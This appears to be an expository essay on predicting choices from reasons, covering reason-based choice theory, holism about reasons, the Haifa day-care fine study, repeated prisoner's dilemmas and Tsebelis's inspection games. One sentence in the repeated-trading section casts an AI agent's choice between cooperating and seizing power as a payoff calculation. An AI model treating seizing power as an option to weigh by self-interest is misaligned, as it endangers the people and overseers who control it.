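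An observer therefore also has to find out which reasons motivate the agent. In Ana's second case, the four weights add up to −1 and she should stay. But if she signs the contract in a week when she isn't thinking about her parents, the weights of the other three reasons add up to +7 and she goes. Dietrich and List leave open what makes a reason motivating. It may be enough that the agent can tell options apart by it, or she may have to pay attention to it, or understand it in more than an abstract way. A policy maker may know that an invasion would lead to war but not be moved by this, because he has no real sense of what a war involves.

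Dietrich and List prove that a single weighing relation can represent all of an agent's preferences, across changes in what motivates her, exactly when those preferences meet two conditions:

1. She is indifferent between two options if the same motivating reasons are true of both.
2. If new reasons start to motivate her, but none of them is true of either of two options, her preference between those two does not change.

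For example, if she comes to care about whether a dinner includes Bordeaux, this should not affect her choice between two dinners without wine.

These conditions do not guarantee that reasons have numerical weights. Dietrich and List imagine a market in which every car has exactly two of three features: speed, size and environmental friendliness. A buyer may meet both conditions and yet rank speed alone above size alone, size alone above friendliness alone, and friendliness alone above speed alone. No numerical weights can represent this circular ranking. It can arise because no car has just one of the features, so the buyer never has to rank all three single features at once. If there is an option for every possible combination of reasons, the ranking cannot be circular.

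The additive formula is a further special case, in which each reason has a fixed weight whatever other reasons are present. In the health care example, weights of 2 for availability and 1 for cheapness give the right preferences. Dietrich and List identify this case with what philosophers call weighing pro tanto reasons, though a reason's weight often depends on which other reasons are present. They also extend the theory to uncertain options. If there is an option for every combination of reasons, the agent ranks gambles by the expected weight of the motivating reasons that turn out to be true. The same kind of calculation gave Ana's 75 per cent threshold. Standard rational choice theory is the special case of their theory in which the set of motivating reasons is large and never changes.

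### Can the theory fail?

If our only evidence about Ana's weights is the choice we want to predict, the theory is circular. If she goes, we conclude that distance from her parents counted for less than 7, and if she stays, that it counted for 7 or more. Either way we conclude that she acted on her weightiest reasons, so no choice could disprove the claim that agents act on their weightiest reasons, and the claim can't be used to predict anything.

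Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, show how easily a theory of choice becomes empty in this way. Someone who takes an apple from a basket with an apple, a banana and a coconut, but takes the banana when the coconut is gone, has no consistent ranking of the three fruits. But if we redescribe the options, as Tversky did with the gambles, so that "an apple with a coconut beside it" is a different option from "an apple without one", a ranking fits. Appealing to reasons doesn't prevent this, because if we count "being the apple in this basket" as a reason, we can explain any pattern of choices. Dietrich and List compare such explanations to answering "I preferred one to the other" when someone asks why you became a teacher and not a banker.

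Their remedy is to decide beforehand which properties could plausibly matter to the agent. If that list is fixed and reasonably short, it rules out some patterns of choice. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about people who adopt a rationale to suit what they have done. Its model departs from the classical prediction only if there are limits on which rationales people can adopt. It recommends taking those limits from existing models where possible. In an auction, for instance, a bidder may claim any value for the object within a given range, and her payoff is that value minus what she pays.

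Dietrich and List (2013) consider a man who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. He comes to care about whether Bordeaux is served, and now prefers the vegan restaurant, although neither place serves wine. This looks like a counterexample to their second condition. They answer that he must also have started to care about whether the food is sophisticated. That may be true, but without separate evidence for it, any counterexample to the condition could be explained away by adding another reason afterwards.

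The best reply to the circularity objection is to estimate the weights from some choices and test them on others. Suppose Ana has already answered two job offers that differed from her present job only in pay and distance. She turned down an extra $3,000 a year to move 200 km from her parents, and accepted an extra $2,500 to move 100 km. Let each 100 km count against an offer as much as a pay cut of c thousand dollars a year. The refusal implies that 2c is at least 3, and the acceptance implies that c is at most 2.5, so c lies between 1.5 and 2.5.

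Now a third firm offers her a job 300 km away, which should cost her between $4,500 and $7,500. We predict that she will accept if it pays $8,000 more and refuse if it pays $4,000 more. If it pays $6,000 more, we can't predict her choice. The first two predictions can be wrong, so the claim that she acts on her weightiest reasons is now testable, provided that we don't add a new reason after seeing her answer. If her choices are partly random, one wrong prediction is weak evidence against the weights, and we need to observe more choices.

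This test assumes that Ana's weights stay the same from one offer to the next. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) objects that all rational-choice theories have to assume basic properties of rationality, and proposes to explain rationality as a social norm that could have been different. The objection has some merit, but we can check this particular assumption. If Ana had accepted $3,000 to move 200 km and refused $2,500 to move 100 km, no fixed weight would fit her choices, because c would have to be both at most 1.5 and at least 2.5.

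A harder problem is that several explanations may fit the same choices. If an employee has turned down three jobs in distant cities, he may dislike distance or cities. Both explanations fit his record, but they lead to opposite predictions about a well-paid job in a distant village. Dietrich and List accept that choices alone may not show which explanation is right, and suggest using other evidence, such as what people say about their reasons. They also favour explanations that name reasons a person could plausibly have, because an explanation that fits past choices by coincidence is likely to fail in new situations.

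Dietrich and List distinguish three ways of predicting unobserved choices. A *cautious* prediction covers only situations that match an observed one in every property under consideration. A *semi-courageous* prediction ignores differences between the options that do not motivate the agent. If someone has always taken the largest fruit in the basket, we can predict her choice from a basket of unfamiliar fruits, as long as the sizes are familiar. A *courageous* prediction also ignores features of the situation that have never affected which reasons motivate her. Each kind of prediction covers more cases than the last, but relies more heavily on the assumption that the reasons behind past choices will continue to motivate the agent in the same way. Dietrich and List give luxury goods as an example. If none of the observed choices involved any, we can't know whether their presence would change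 what the agent cares about.

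## How context and alternatives change the weight of a reason

The forecast about Ana's third job offer assumed that distance from her parents would matter as much as it had in the first two. Suppose her brother lived near their parents when she answered the earlier offers and has since emigrated. Moving away now counts more heavily against an offer, because nobody else can drive her parents to the hospital. A forecast based on her weights from a year ago could therefore be wrong, even if they were measured perfectly.

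### Conditions and modifiers

Ana's brother matters indirectly to whether she should stay or go, by changing how much something else counts rather than by being a reason himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Weighing Reasons* divides such indirect factors into conditions and modifiers. A condition determines whether a consideration is a reason at all, like a light switch, while a modifier determines how weighty the reason is, like a dimmer.

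Promising to do something is normally a reason to do it. But a promise extracted by threats may be no reason at all, and philosophers call the coercion a disabler. The opposite of a disabler is an enabler, like the unlocked Mercedes in Jake's story. A creature's sentience may also be an enabler, which would explain why benefits to beavers give us reasons but benefits to bacteria don't.

Someone's need is a reason to help them, and the absence of other helpers is an amplifier, which makes that reason stronger. If the person got into trouble through their own fault, that fault may be an attenuator, which makes the reason weaker. Ana's reason to stay was weaker while her brother lived near their parents, so his presence was an attenuator.

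A disabled reason is easy to confuse with an outweighed one, since neither leads to action. In Ross's example, a man breaks a trivial appointment to prevent an accident. He still has a reason to keep the appointment, so if the police arrive and take over, he should go and meet his friend. A man who had made his promise at gunpoint would behave the same way until the police arrived, but he would then have no reason to go.

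### Atomism and holism

*Atomism* is the view that if a consideration is a reason in one context, it is a reason in every other context, on the same side and with the same weight. *Holists* deny this. Jonathan Dancy, whose *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) did much to popularize holism, supports it with cases like the coerced promise and the person in need. He also thinks that a reason can change sides. Someone's enjoyment of an activity is normally a reason to help them do it, but if they enjoy humiliating people, their enjoyment is a reason not to help. Cullity and Ralf Bader, both holists, deny that this is a genuine example of a reason changing sides.

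An atomist can deal with the coerced promise by describing the reason more fully. Perhaps the reason is that I promised freely, and a free promise weighs the same everywhere. Relationships are harder to treat this way. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, imagines that he can save either his wife or two strangers. If each life gave him an equal reason, the reasons to save the strangers would outweigh the reason to save his wife, yet it seems permissible for him to save her. An atomist can add the marriage as a second reason to save her. But then Tucker would have to think that he ought to save the strangers if he stood to lose only his wife, and that losing his marriage as well tips the balance. Tucker finds this comically awkward. He thinks the husband cares about one thing, his wife, and that the marriage amplifies his reason to save her.

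Tucker assumes that the husband's motives match his reasons. An atomist might reply that people in love weigh their reasons badly, but would still have to explain why it is appropriate for him to care so much more about his wife than about a stranger.

Dancy believes that holism leads to *particularism*, on which reasons depend on context in so many ways that no finite set of principles could describe them. That would make forecasting harder, because nobody could ever finish checking whether a weight carries over from one case to another. Tucker rejects the step from holism to particularism. He borrows an observation from Cullity about physical weight, which also depends on circumstances. You weigh less in space than on Earth, and slightly less when the Moon is overhead. But a few facts about the mass and position of other bodies settle what you weigh. Likewise, the weight of a promise could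 depend on only a few things, such as whether anyone used threats.

Selim Berker and Josh Gert have also argued that particularism conflicts with commonsense features of reasons, though Andrea Lechler has defended particularism against Berker. Gert seems to think these features favour atomism, while Cullity and Tucker think a moderate holism can accommodate them.

If moderate holism is right, a forecaster can start from what Tucker calls a reason's *default weight*, its weight apart from any particular context. She can then go through a list of conditions and modifiers to work out its *embedded weight*, its weight in the situation at hand. Coercion, fault and the absence of other helpers are on that list in the cases that support holism, but those cases don't show that the list is endless.

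### Weights that depend on the alternative

A reason's weight can also depend on what the agent would do instead. Frances Kamm devised a puzzle about this in 1985, and the Stanford Encyclopedia works through it with illustrative numbers. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you see a child in a burning building.

If you can save a child from a fire and only have to break a promise to do it, you must save the child. The child's life gives you a reason that weighs 100, and the promise gives you one that weighs only 25. If you made no promise but going in would burn you severely, it seems permissible to stand by, so your reason for standing by must weigh at least 100. The Encyclopedia gives it a weight of 500.

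In Kamm's case, you made the promise and the fire would burn you. You can stand by, save the child or go to the café. Standing by now seems wrong, because if you are not going to save the child, you should at least keep your promise. But it is strange that a reason that can match one with a weight of 100 should be outweighed by one with a weight of 25.

| Choice | Weight for standing by | Weight for the alternative |
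|---|---|---|
| Stand by or save the child | 500 (you avoid the burns) | 100 (the child lives) |
| Stand by or go to the café | 0 (you avoid the burns either way) | 25 (you keep your promise) |

The 500 is the weight of avoiding the burns. Standing by has that advantage over saving the child, but not over going to the café, where you would also be safe. Philosophers call a reason contrastive if its weight, or whether it applies at all, depends on the alternative. In Justin Snedegar's example, a mid-priced shop's prices are a reason to go to a cheaper shop instead, but not to a more expensive one.

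The additive formula already allows for this kind of contrast, since the burns drop out of the sum when neither option involves them. Ana's higher pay weighs 6 when the alternative is to stay in her present job, but nothing when the alternative is a job in her own city at the same higher salary. Someone who had noted only that "the pay weighs 6 with Ana" would overestimate her reason to move in the second case.

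Since 500 is more than 100, the numbers also imply that it is wrong to save the child if that means suffering severe burns, but doing so is surely permissible and even admirable. Gert's distinction between two kinds of weight, explained below, solves this problem.

### Adding reasons together

Two reasons together may count for more or less than the sum of what each would count for alone. Shelly Kagan used the term "additive fallacy" for the assumption that each factor in a case makes a separate contribution to the moral verdict, and that these contributions add up. Tucker thinks addition is safe if we are careful about what we add.

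In an example from John Horty, heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together they are a weaker reason than either alone, because rain makes the heat more bearable. Tucker replies, much as Cullity did about the trip to hospital, that heat and rain count against the run only because they make it miserable, so only the misery should be weighed.

Other reasons overlap. One reason not to shoot Vic is that it would cause him pain, and another is that it would cause him severe pain, but the severe pain already includes the pain. Tucker compares adding the weights of these two reasons to weighing the top 60 per cent of a phone, then the bottom 60 per cent, and adding the results. The total is 120 per cent of the phone's weight because it counts the middle 20 per cent twice, so we have to subtract that part once.

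A case adapted from Shyam Nair concerns reasons for an action that serves several ends. You have to pay a $25 toll to cross the bridge into town. Dinner there with friends would be worth $20 to you, and a film $15. Together they would justify the toll, but they are at the same time. Since you can have only one, your reason to cross is worth at most $20, and you should stay home.

Addition is harder to defend when the reasons are basic, compatible and separate. Tucker supposes that a benefit to Bert alone or to Ernie alone gives you a reason that weighs 10, but that benefits to both weigh only 18 together, because each further benefit counts for a little less. He saves addition by treating each benefit as an attenuator of the other, so that each weighs 9 when you can help both men.

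Reasons can also gain weight when combined with other reasons. If Ana had a partner, a job in the new city for only one of them might be worth little, but jobs for both could be worth a great deal. On Tucker's approach, each job would amplify the reason that the other provides. Ralph Wedgwood has suggested that reasons sometimes interact to create a new reason, which here would be that the couple could move together.

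Dalia Drai objects that a holist can protect addition from any counterexample by picking whatever modifiers give the right total. Weights inferred from the choice they were supposed to predict had the same problem. Tucker answers that a modifier has to work in the same way across a wide range of cases, so one invented to get the right total in a single case will give implausible results in others.

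That answers Drai well, but it doesn't solve the forecaster's problem. Suppose the reason against helping both Bert and Ernie weighs 19. A forecaster who measured each benefit separately would add 10 and 10 and predict that you will help them. But you give the two benefits a combined weight of 18, so you don't. To predict this correctly, the forecaster would have to see how you choose when both men could benefit, or know beforehand how much less weight you give to each further benefit.

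### Reasons not to act on a reason

Joseph Raz and T. M. Scanlon argue that there are also *exclusionary reasons*, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, you promise your partner that you will spend your next bonus with only your daughter's good in mind, and not your own enjoyment of coffee. When the bonus arrives, you notice a fancy espresso machine. Your enjoyment of it would still be a reason to buy it, with its usual weight, so the promise is neither a disabler nor an attenuator. But you are not permitted to act on that reason. If your daughter is already very happy and the money would do little for her, you may have to spend it on her even though the balance of reasons strongly favours the machine.

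Raz thinks it a merit of his view that people sometimes ought to act against the balance of reasons, while Ruth Chang, Daniel Whiting and Cullity think it a defect. Whiting also doubts that exclusionary reasons are possible. You can have a reason not to buy a machine, and not buy it for that reason. But an exclusionary reason would be a reason not to let enjoyment be your motive for buying it, and Whiting denies that anyone can, for a reason, refrain from acting on a particular motive. Sophie Keeling replies that we call beliefs rational or irrational, so we must have whatever kind of control over them such criticism requires. If we do, she argues, we have the same kind of control over the reasons we act for.

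However that dispute is resolved, we can't represent your promise simply as a weight against buying the machine. If it were your daughter who wanted to learn to make coffee, you could buy it for her sake and keep your word. An observer who counts the promise as a reason against the machine will expect you to refuse even then, while one who leaves the promise out will expect you to buy the machine for yourself.

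### When the reasons leave several acts open

Even if we know what every reason weighs in a given situation, the reasons may not single out one act. Raz thought that people usually see good reasons for several options and stronger reasons for none, so something other than their reasons, which he called the will, must explain why they choose one rather than another. Bridges (2023), in *Beyond ‘Rationalism’*, accepts Raz's description but not his conclusion, which follows only if an explanation of why someone did one thing must also explain why she didn't do another. Bridges thinks we often don't need that. If a woman drives downtown to get a haircut, the haircut can explain the trip even if she has nothing to say about why she didn't take the train.

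If Bridges is right, open choices are another case in which a reason explains an act that it could not have predicted. Predicting whether the woman will take the car or the train requires a comparison of the two options, which the explanation leaves out.

Sometimes a choice is open because the reasons tie, as Ana's did when we took away the interesting work. But a small change is enough to break a tie. If two reasons weigh 5 each and one rises to 5.001, an observer who knows about the change can make a prediction again. Exact ties also seem too rare to explain how often we are free to do any of several things.

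Other choices are open because we can't compare the options exactly, as with Cullity's restaurants and concert. Chang calls such options *on a par* when neither is better than the other. A career in philosophy may be on a par with one in law, and an extra $100 a year for the philosopher would not settle the choice. Parity therefore leaves a choice open despite small improvements to one option, and an observer may not know how large an improvement would settle it. Miriam Schoenfield objects that parity conflicts with standard decision theory, while Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl reject it partly because of how comparative words work in ordinary language.

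In the burning building case, saving the child is better than standing by, even if you are severely burned, yet if you made no promise, you may do either. Parity cannot explain this, because the two acts are not on a par. Gert explains it by giving each reason two weights. Its *justifying weight* is how good it is at making an act permissible, and its *requiring weight* is how good it is at making the alternatives impermissible. Tucker's *The Weight of Reasons* gives the example of buying yourself a nice dinner when the money would do more good at a charity. Your enjoyment is enough to make the dinner permissible, but it does not require you to eat out.

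On this view, an act is permissible if no alternative has requiring weight that exceeds the act's justifying weight. Tucker (2020), in *The Dual Scale Model of Weighing Reasons*, uses two scales because an ordinary balance can't represent this. On an ordinary balance, whatever pushes one pan down pushes the other up just as hard, so every reason would have to justify and require in the same proportion.

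Gert's distinction also corrects the numbers in Kamm's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia assigns avoiding the burns a justifying weight of 500 but a requiring weight of only 5, and assigns saving the child's life 100 of each. Suppose the promise has 25 of each, and that the weights can be added together.

| Act | Its justifying weight against the alternative's requiring weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
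| Save the child | 100 against 5 (standing by); 100 against 30 (café) | Permissible |
| Go to the café | 525 against 100 (saving); 25 against 0 (standing by) | Permissible |
| Stand by | 500 against 100 (saving); 0 against 25 (café) | Impermissible |

Most people would say that you may save the child or go to the café, but you may not just stand there.

Tenenbaum worries that reasons of this kind would let people switch between options arbitrarily. Bedke and Snedegar object that we can't tell from the two weights which of several permissible acts is best. Daniel Muñoz proposes that the better act is the one with more requiring weight. Saving the child would then be better than going to the café, because its requiring weight is 100 and the café's is 30.

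If the child were holding a small dog, you would have more reason to go into the building, but you still wouldn't be required to. But neither these verdicts nor Muñoz's ranking predicts whether you will go in. Two people can agree on all these weights, and one may save the child while the other walks on to the café. To predict what someone will do, we would have to know how strongly the danger and the child's need each move that person.

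### A fine that made parents later

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports an experiment in which adding a reason not to do something led people to do it more. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. The parents' contract did not mention lateness.

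For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late collections. Then six randomly chosen centres put up a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of 10 minutes or more. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine was small but not trivial. The other four centres were the control group. At the start of week 17, the six centres withdrew the fine without giving a reason.

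| Average late collections per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine in six centres) | Weeks 17–20 (no fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four control centres | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled in the centres with the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. The starting difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and the control group showed no significant trend. With about 34 children in each fined centre, the share collected late rose from roughly one in twenty to one in ten, so most parents still came on time. But an observer who counted the 10-shekel fine only as an extra reason to be punctual would have wrongly predicted that lateness would fall.

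One explanation is that parents took the fine as a sign that the centre would not exclude their child for repeated lateness. Before the fine, they did not know whether it would. In Gneezy and Rustichini's model, some owners are willing to exclude a child and others can only charge a fine. Parents can't tell which kind of owner they have, so they limit their lateness. Once an owner charges a fine, they conclude that she is the second kind.

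Suppose coming late is worth 30 shekels to a father, but he thinks it carries a 1 per cent risk that the centre will exclude his child, which would cost him 5,000. The expected cost of coming late is 50 shekels, so he comes on time. If he concludes from the 10-shekel fine that nothing worse will happen, the expected cost falls to 10 shekels, and he comes late. When the centre drops the fine, he has even less reason to come on time. On this account, his estimate of the risk changes but his values don't. The account also fits the rise in lateness over three or four weeks, as would happen if parents were testing what the centres would tolerate.

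Another explanation relies on social norms. Before the fine, parents may have seen the waiting teacher as generous and felt that they should not take advantage of her. Once lateness had a price, they could buy extra time without guilt. If so, the fine disabled or weakened a reason that had kept them punctual. This does not explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, so Gneezy and Rustichini add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity," and admit that they then have three norms to explain three facts.

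They do have some support from another experiment, in which they paid people a flat 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. The people they also offered 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse than those they offered nothing extra.

Gneezy and Rustichini also consider a third possibility, that lateness spread because one more late parent makes almost no difference to a teacher who is already waiting for others. They conclude that they can't tell from their data whether the explanation based on information or the one based on norms is right.

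In *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'*, the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein (2005) doubted the finding itself. He complained, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Revenge of the Game Theorist*, that nobody had checked whether the research assistants' records were accurate and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks, and the managers agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness again rose in the six centres with the fine but not in the four without it, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. Because the same researchers ran both studies, with a fine of the same size, the second study answers Rubinstein's doubts about the records better than it shows that the effect is general.

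The second study also followed individual families. Those who were late more often before the fine were late more often during and after it, and in the centres with the fine their lateness increased the most. A family's record therefore helped predict how it would respond to the fine.

Gneezy and Rustichini did not claim that every fine would increase lateness, and they expected a large enough one to reduce it. When a French city introduced fines at its municipal day-care centres, the results contradicted those from Haifa, but the French scheme differed in several ways. The city explained the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff, and the amount rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. The city could also exclude a child as a last resort, so parents could not conclude that a fine was the worst that could happen.

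## When other agents respond to the same reasons

One explanation of the Haifa results is that parents came late because they had changed their minds about what the owner of the day-care centre would do. The owner had also considered what the parents would do when setting the fine. Game theory is the study of choices like these, where each agent's best option depends on what the others choose.

An option is a player's *best response* if it serves her best given what the other players do. The players' choices form a *Nash equilibrium* when each is a best response to the others, so that nobody could gain by changing only her own choice. An incentive, such as higher pay or a lower fine, is an instrumental reason to do something. But X may not be a player's best response even if she has an incentive to do it, because X could provoke a reaction that harms her. If a game has several equilibria,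 X may be a best response in one but not in another.

### A partner who never forgives

Bea and Carl trade goods by post every month. Each can send the agreed goods (cooperate) or send junk (defect). The table lists Bea's payoff first. A game whose payoffs are ranked this way is called a *prisoner's dilemma*.

| | Carl cooperates | Carl defects |
|---|---|---|
| Bea cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Bea defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

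If they trade only once, defecting earns Bea 2 points more than cooperating when Carl cooperates and 1 point more when he defects. The same is true for Carl, so both defect and get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would have got by both cooperating.

Now suppose they expect to go on trading. A *discount factor*, written δ, measures how much a point next month is worth compared with a point now, and it can allow for the chance that the trade will end before then. Carl never forgives. He cooperates until Bea defects, then defects in every later month. Bea compares two totals:

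Cooperate every month: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Defect now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

The second total has only 1 point for each later month because, once Carl always defects, Bea can do no better than defect too. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting is worth 9. At 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7, so she defects.

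Defecting gains Bea 2 points this month whatever the discount factor, so she has the same reason to defect at 0.8 as at 0.4. But at 0.8 she would then lose 2 points in every later month, and that loss is worth 8 points now. Delaying doesn't help, because she would face the same comparison in any later month. Anyone weighing a one-off gain against a lasting relationship can do the same calculation, including an AI agent choosing between cooperation and seizing power.

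The sum depends on there always being a chance of another month. If Bea and Carl both knew that the trade would end in December, neither would have anything to lose by defecting that month. Since defection in December would then happen anyway, the threat of it would deter neither of them from defecting in November. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, back to the first.

### Several equilibria with the same payoffs

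If Bea and Carl both use Carl's unforgiving strategy, and δ is 0.8, they are in equilibrium and always cooperate. But they are also in equilibrium if both defect every month, whatever the other does. Against a partner who will defect anyway, Bea gets 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so she should defect, and so should Carl. They could also take turns, with Bea cheating Carl in odd months and Carl cheating Bea in even months, and both defecting permanently if either breaks the pattern. Bea then gets about 13.9 points and Carl 11.1, and neither could gain by breaking the pattern.

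So an observer could know every payoff and the discount factor, assume that both traders are rational, and still not know whether they will cooperate always, never or half the time. Game theorists have tried to rule out some equilibria by adding further requirements of rationality, but Breitmoser calls the repeated prisoner's dilemma "notoriously resistant" to this and thinks that its resistance severely obstructs reliable predictions. Early experiments found that people do cooperate in the game. This evidence about people is useful to a forecaster, but nobody could have derived it from the payoffs.

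We can predict more if we know what Bea expects of Carl. Suppose she thinks he is either unforgiving or a trader who always defects. At a discount factor of 0.8, starting with cooperation gains her 6 points if he is unforgiving and loses her 1 if he always defects, so she expects to do better by cooperating if she thinks the chance that he is unforgiving is above one in seven. At 0.6, the gain falls to 1 point and the chance must be above one in two, and at 0.5 she would have to be certain that he is unforgiving.

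Players may also settle on an equilibrium by following a signal they can all see. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, points out that players who want to match one another have an incentive to use such a signal, though he knew of no theory that could pick out the equilibrium without one. In Bea and Carl's case, the signal might be the custom of their trade. A forecaster would then learn more by asking how other traders behave than by measuring the payoffs more exactly.

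### Speeding and police patrols

Tsebelis was mainly interested in games where no pair of definite choices is stable. Suppose a driver gains 1 point by speeding but is fined F if the police inspect. The police lose 1 point by inspecting and gain 5 by catching a speeder.

| | Police inspect | Police do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Driver speeds | 1 − F, 4 | 1, 0 |
| Driver keeps to the limit | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

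Let F be 4. If the police always inspect, the driver should keep to the limit. But then the police are wasting their time and should stop inspecting. The driver should then speed, and the police should start inspecting again. The only equilibrium is in *mixed strategies*, meaning that each player chooses each option with some probability.

Each side's probability has to leave the other side indifferent, or the other would settle on one option and the cycle would start again. If the police inspect with probability q, speeding is worth 1 − qF on average. The driver is indifferent when this is 0, so q = 1/F. If the driver speeds with probability p, inspecting is worth 5p − 1 on average, so the police are indifferent when p = 1/5. With a fine of 4, the police inspect a quarter of the time and the driver speeds a fifth of the time.

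Doubling the fine to 8 halves the inspection rate to 12.5 per cent and leaves the speeding rate at 20 per cent. At first, with inspections still at 25 per cent, the expected fine is 2 points and nobody wants to speed. The police then have nobody to catch, so they cut their patrols, and drivers begin to speed again. In the new equilibrium the expected fine is 12.5 per cent of 8, or 1 point, the same as before, so drivers have no more reason to slow down.

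Reducing speeding in this model requires changing the police's payoffs. If the police gained 10 points from a catch, they would be indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when 10 per cent of drivers sped, so speeding would halve while inspections stayed at 25 per cent.

Tsebelis calls the mistake of ignoring such reactions the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who acted as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint. Someone without an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as fixed, because it doesn't depend on whether he goes out. A driver may treat the chance of meeting a patrol in a similar way, estimating it from past experience, but that chance depends on how many people speed. Tsebelis argues that the economic theory of crime, which predicts that harsher penalties reduce offending, wrongly assumes that the police don't respond to offenders' behaviour.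 He makes the same objection to welfare policies meant to reduce crime by making honest life more attractive. In his model, these policies, like harsher penalties, reduce enforcement and leave the crime rate unchanged.

He extends the argument to regulated firms, countries threatened with economic sanctions, and employees whose managers monitor them. A manager could still have a good reason to raise penalties, since she would then need to monitor less often.

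Even if Tsebelis is right, we can predict only that about one driver in five will speed, not which drivers or on which days. His result also requires a fine larger than the gain from speeding. If the fine were half a point, every driver would speed, even if the police inspected everyone. Raising the fine from 0.5 to 4 points would cut speeding from 100 per cent to 20 per cent, but raising it from 4 to 8 would not reduce it further.

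Tsebelis's evidence from actual crime was indirect. He quotes a 1978 review by Daniel Nagin for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found the evidence insufficient to confirm that penalties deter. This finding fits Tsebelis's model, but it would also fit if penalties do deter and the studies were too poor to detect the effect.

### Can the police commit themselves?

In Tsebelis's model, the police can cut patrols as soon as drivers slow down. *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1992) shows that his result fails if the policy-maker moves first. Suppose a legislature requires the police to inspect exactly 20 per cent of drivers. With a fine of 4, speeding is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 on average, so everyone speeds. Raising the fine to 8 lowers that to 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so everyone stops speeding, because the police can't respond to the higher fine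 by inspecting fewer drivers.

Tsebelis had considered police who move first, and replied that if they inspected more often than the equilibrium rate, drivers would stop speeding and the police would want to cut back. That reply fails if somebody can hold the police to the higher rate. Tullock (1995), in *Further Comments on Penalty and Crime*, raises the related objection that Tsebelis's argument requires unsupervised police, and real police have supervisors. Tullock also thinks the punishment should be measured by the prison time a criminal can really expect, which may be much less than the statutory term.

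The police may not need a law to commit them to an inspection rate. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, studies a single far-sighted inspector who faces a population of short-sighted potential offenders. He finds that this inspector does as well as one who could commit to a rate. This is a reason to take seriously William Bianco's complaint, made in an exchange with Tsebelis (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, *Crime and Punishment*, 1990), that the game should be a repeated one. As with Bea and Carl, a player who looks ahead may turn down a gain that a short-sighted player would take.

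We can't predict how much drivers will speed without also knowing what the police want, even if the police can commit to an inspection rate. When the fine is 4, a force that cared only about catching speeders could do best by announcing a rate just under 25 per cent. Every driver would then speed, and the police would gain almost 1 point per driver on average, compared with 0 in the mixed equilibrium. A force that cared about safety would announce a rate just above 25 per cent, and none of the same drivers would speed.

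Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, accept Tsebelis's criticism of decision theory but find that his result holds in some games and not in others, depending on how a player is linked to others in a similar position. Suppose half the drivers drive lorries, patrols can't single lorries out, and the fine rises from 4 to 8 for lorry drivers only. Inspections stay at 25 per cent, because that rate leaves car drivers indifferent. Lorry drivers now stop speeding altogether, while car drivers speed 40 per cent of the time. The overall rate is still 20 per cent, as Tsebelis would predict, but the drivers whose fine rose have changed their behaviour.

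In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) answered his critics with two more models, one in which neither side has full information about the other and one with more than two strategies. Both give his original result. The disagreement is therefore largely about which model fits a given police force, and in particular whether anything stops the force from reducing patrols when offending falls.

### Theft in the laboratory

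In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) tested the prediction with 196 people. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) gives details of what appears to be the same experiment. Subjects in Leipzig first earned money in a quiz. The computer then made half of them potential thieves and half inspectors, and sorted them into new groups of two thieves and two inspectors in each of 30 periods. The two thieves could steal from each other. For each theft, the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each inspector could spend 5 points to check one thief, and received 10 if that thief had stolen.

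The punishment for a thief was 6 points in half of the periods and 25 in the other half. Some sessions began with the low punishment and others with the high one. According to the formula for the driver, inspectors should check with probability 5/6 under the low punishment and 5/25 under the high one. Thieves should steal half the time under both.

| Punishment | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
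|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 50% | 54–72% | 83% | 48–64% |
| 25 points | 50% | 33–52% | 20% | 31–56% |

The observed ranges run from the lower to the upper quartile of the rates in each period, combined across the two orders of punishment. Inspection fell when the punishment was high, as Tsebelis's argument implies, but by much less than the theory predicted. Theft also fell, by about 20 percentage points whichever punishment came first, although the theory predicted no change.

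The subjects did not respond optimally to one another. Under the low punishment, a thief facing an inspection rate of 55 per cent could expect to gain 5 points and lose 3.3 to punishment, so stealing was always the better choice, but many subjects didn't steal. Under the high punishment, at an inspection rate of 40 per cent, the expected loss was 10 points, and between a third and a half still stole.

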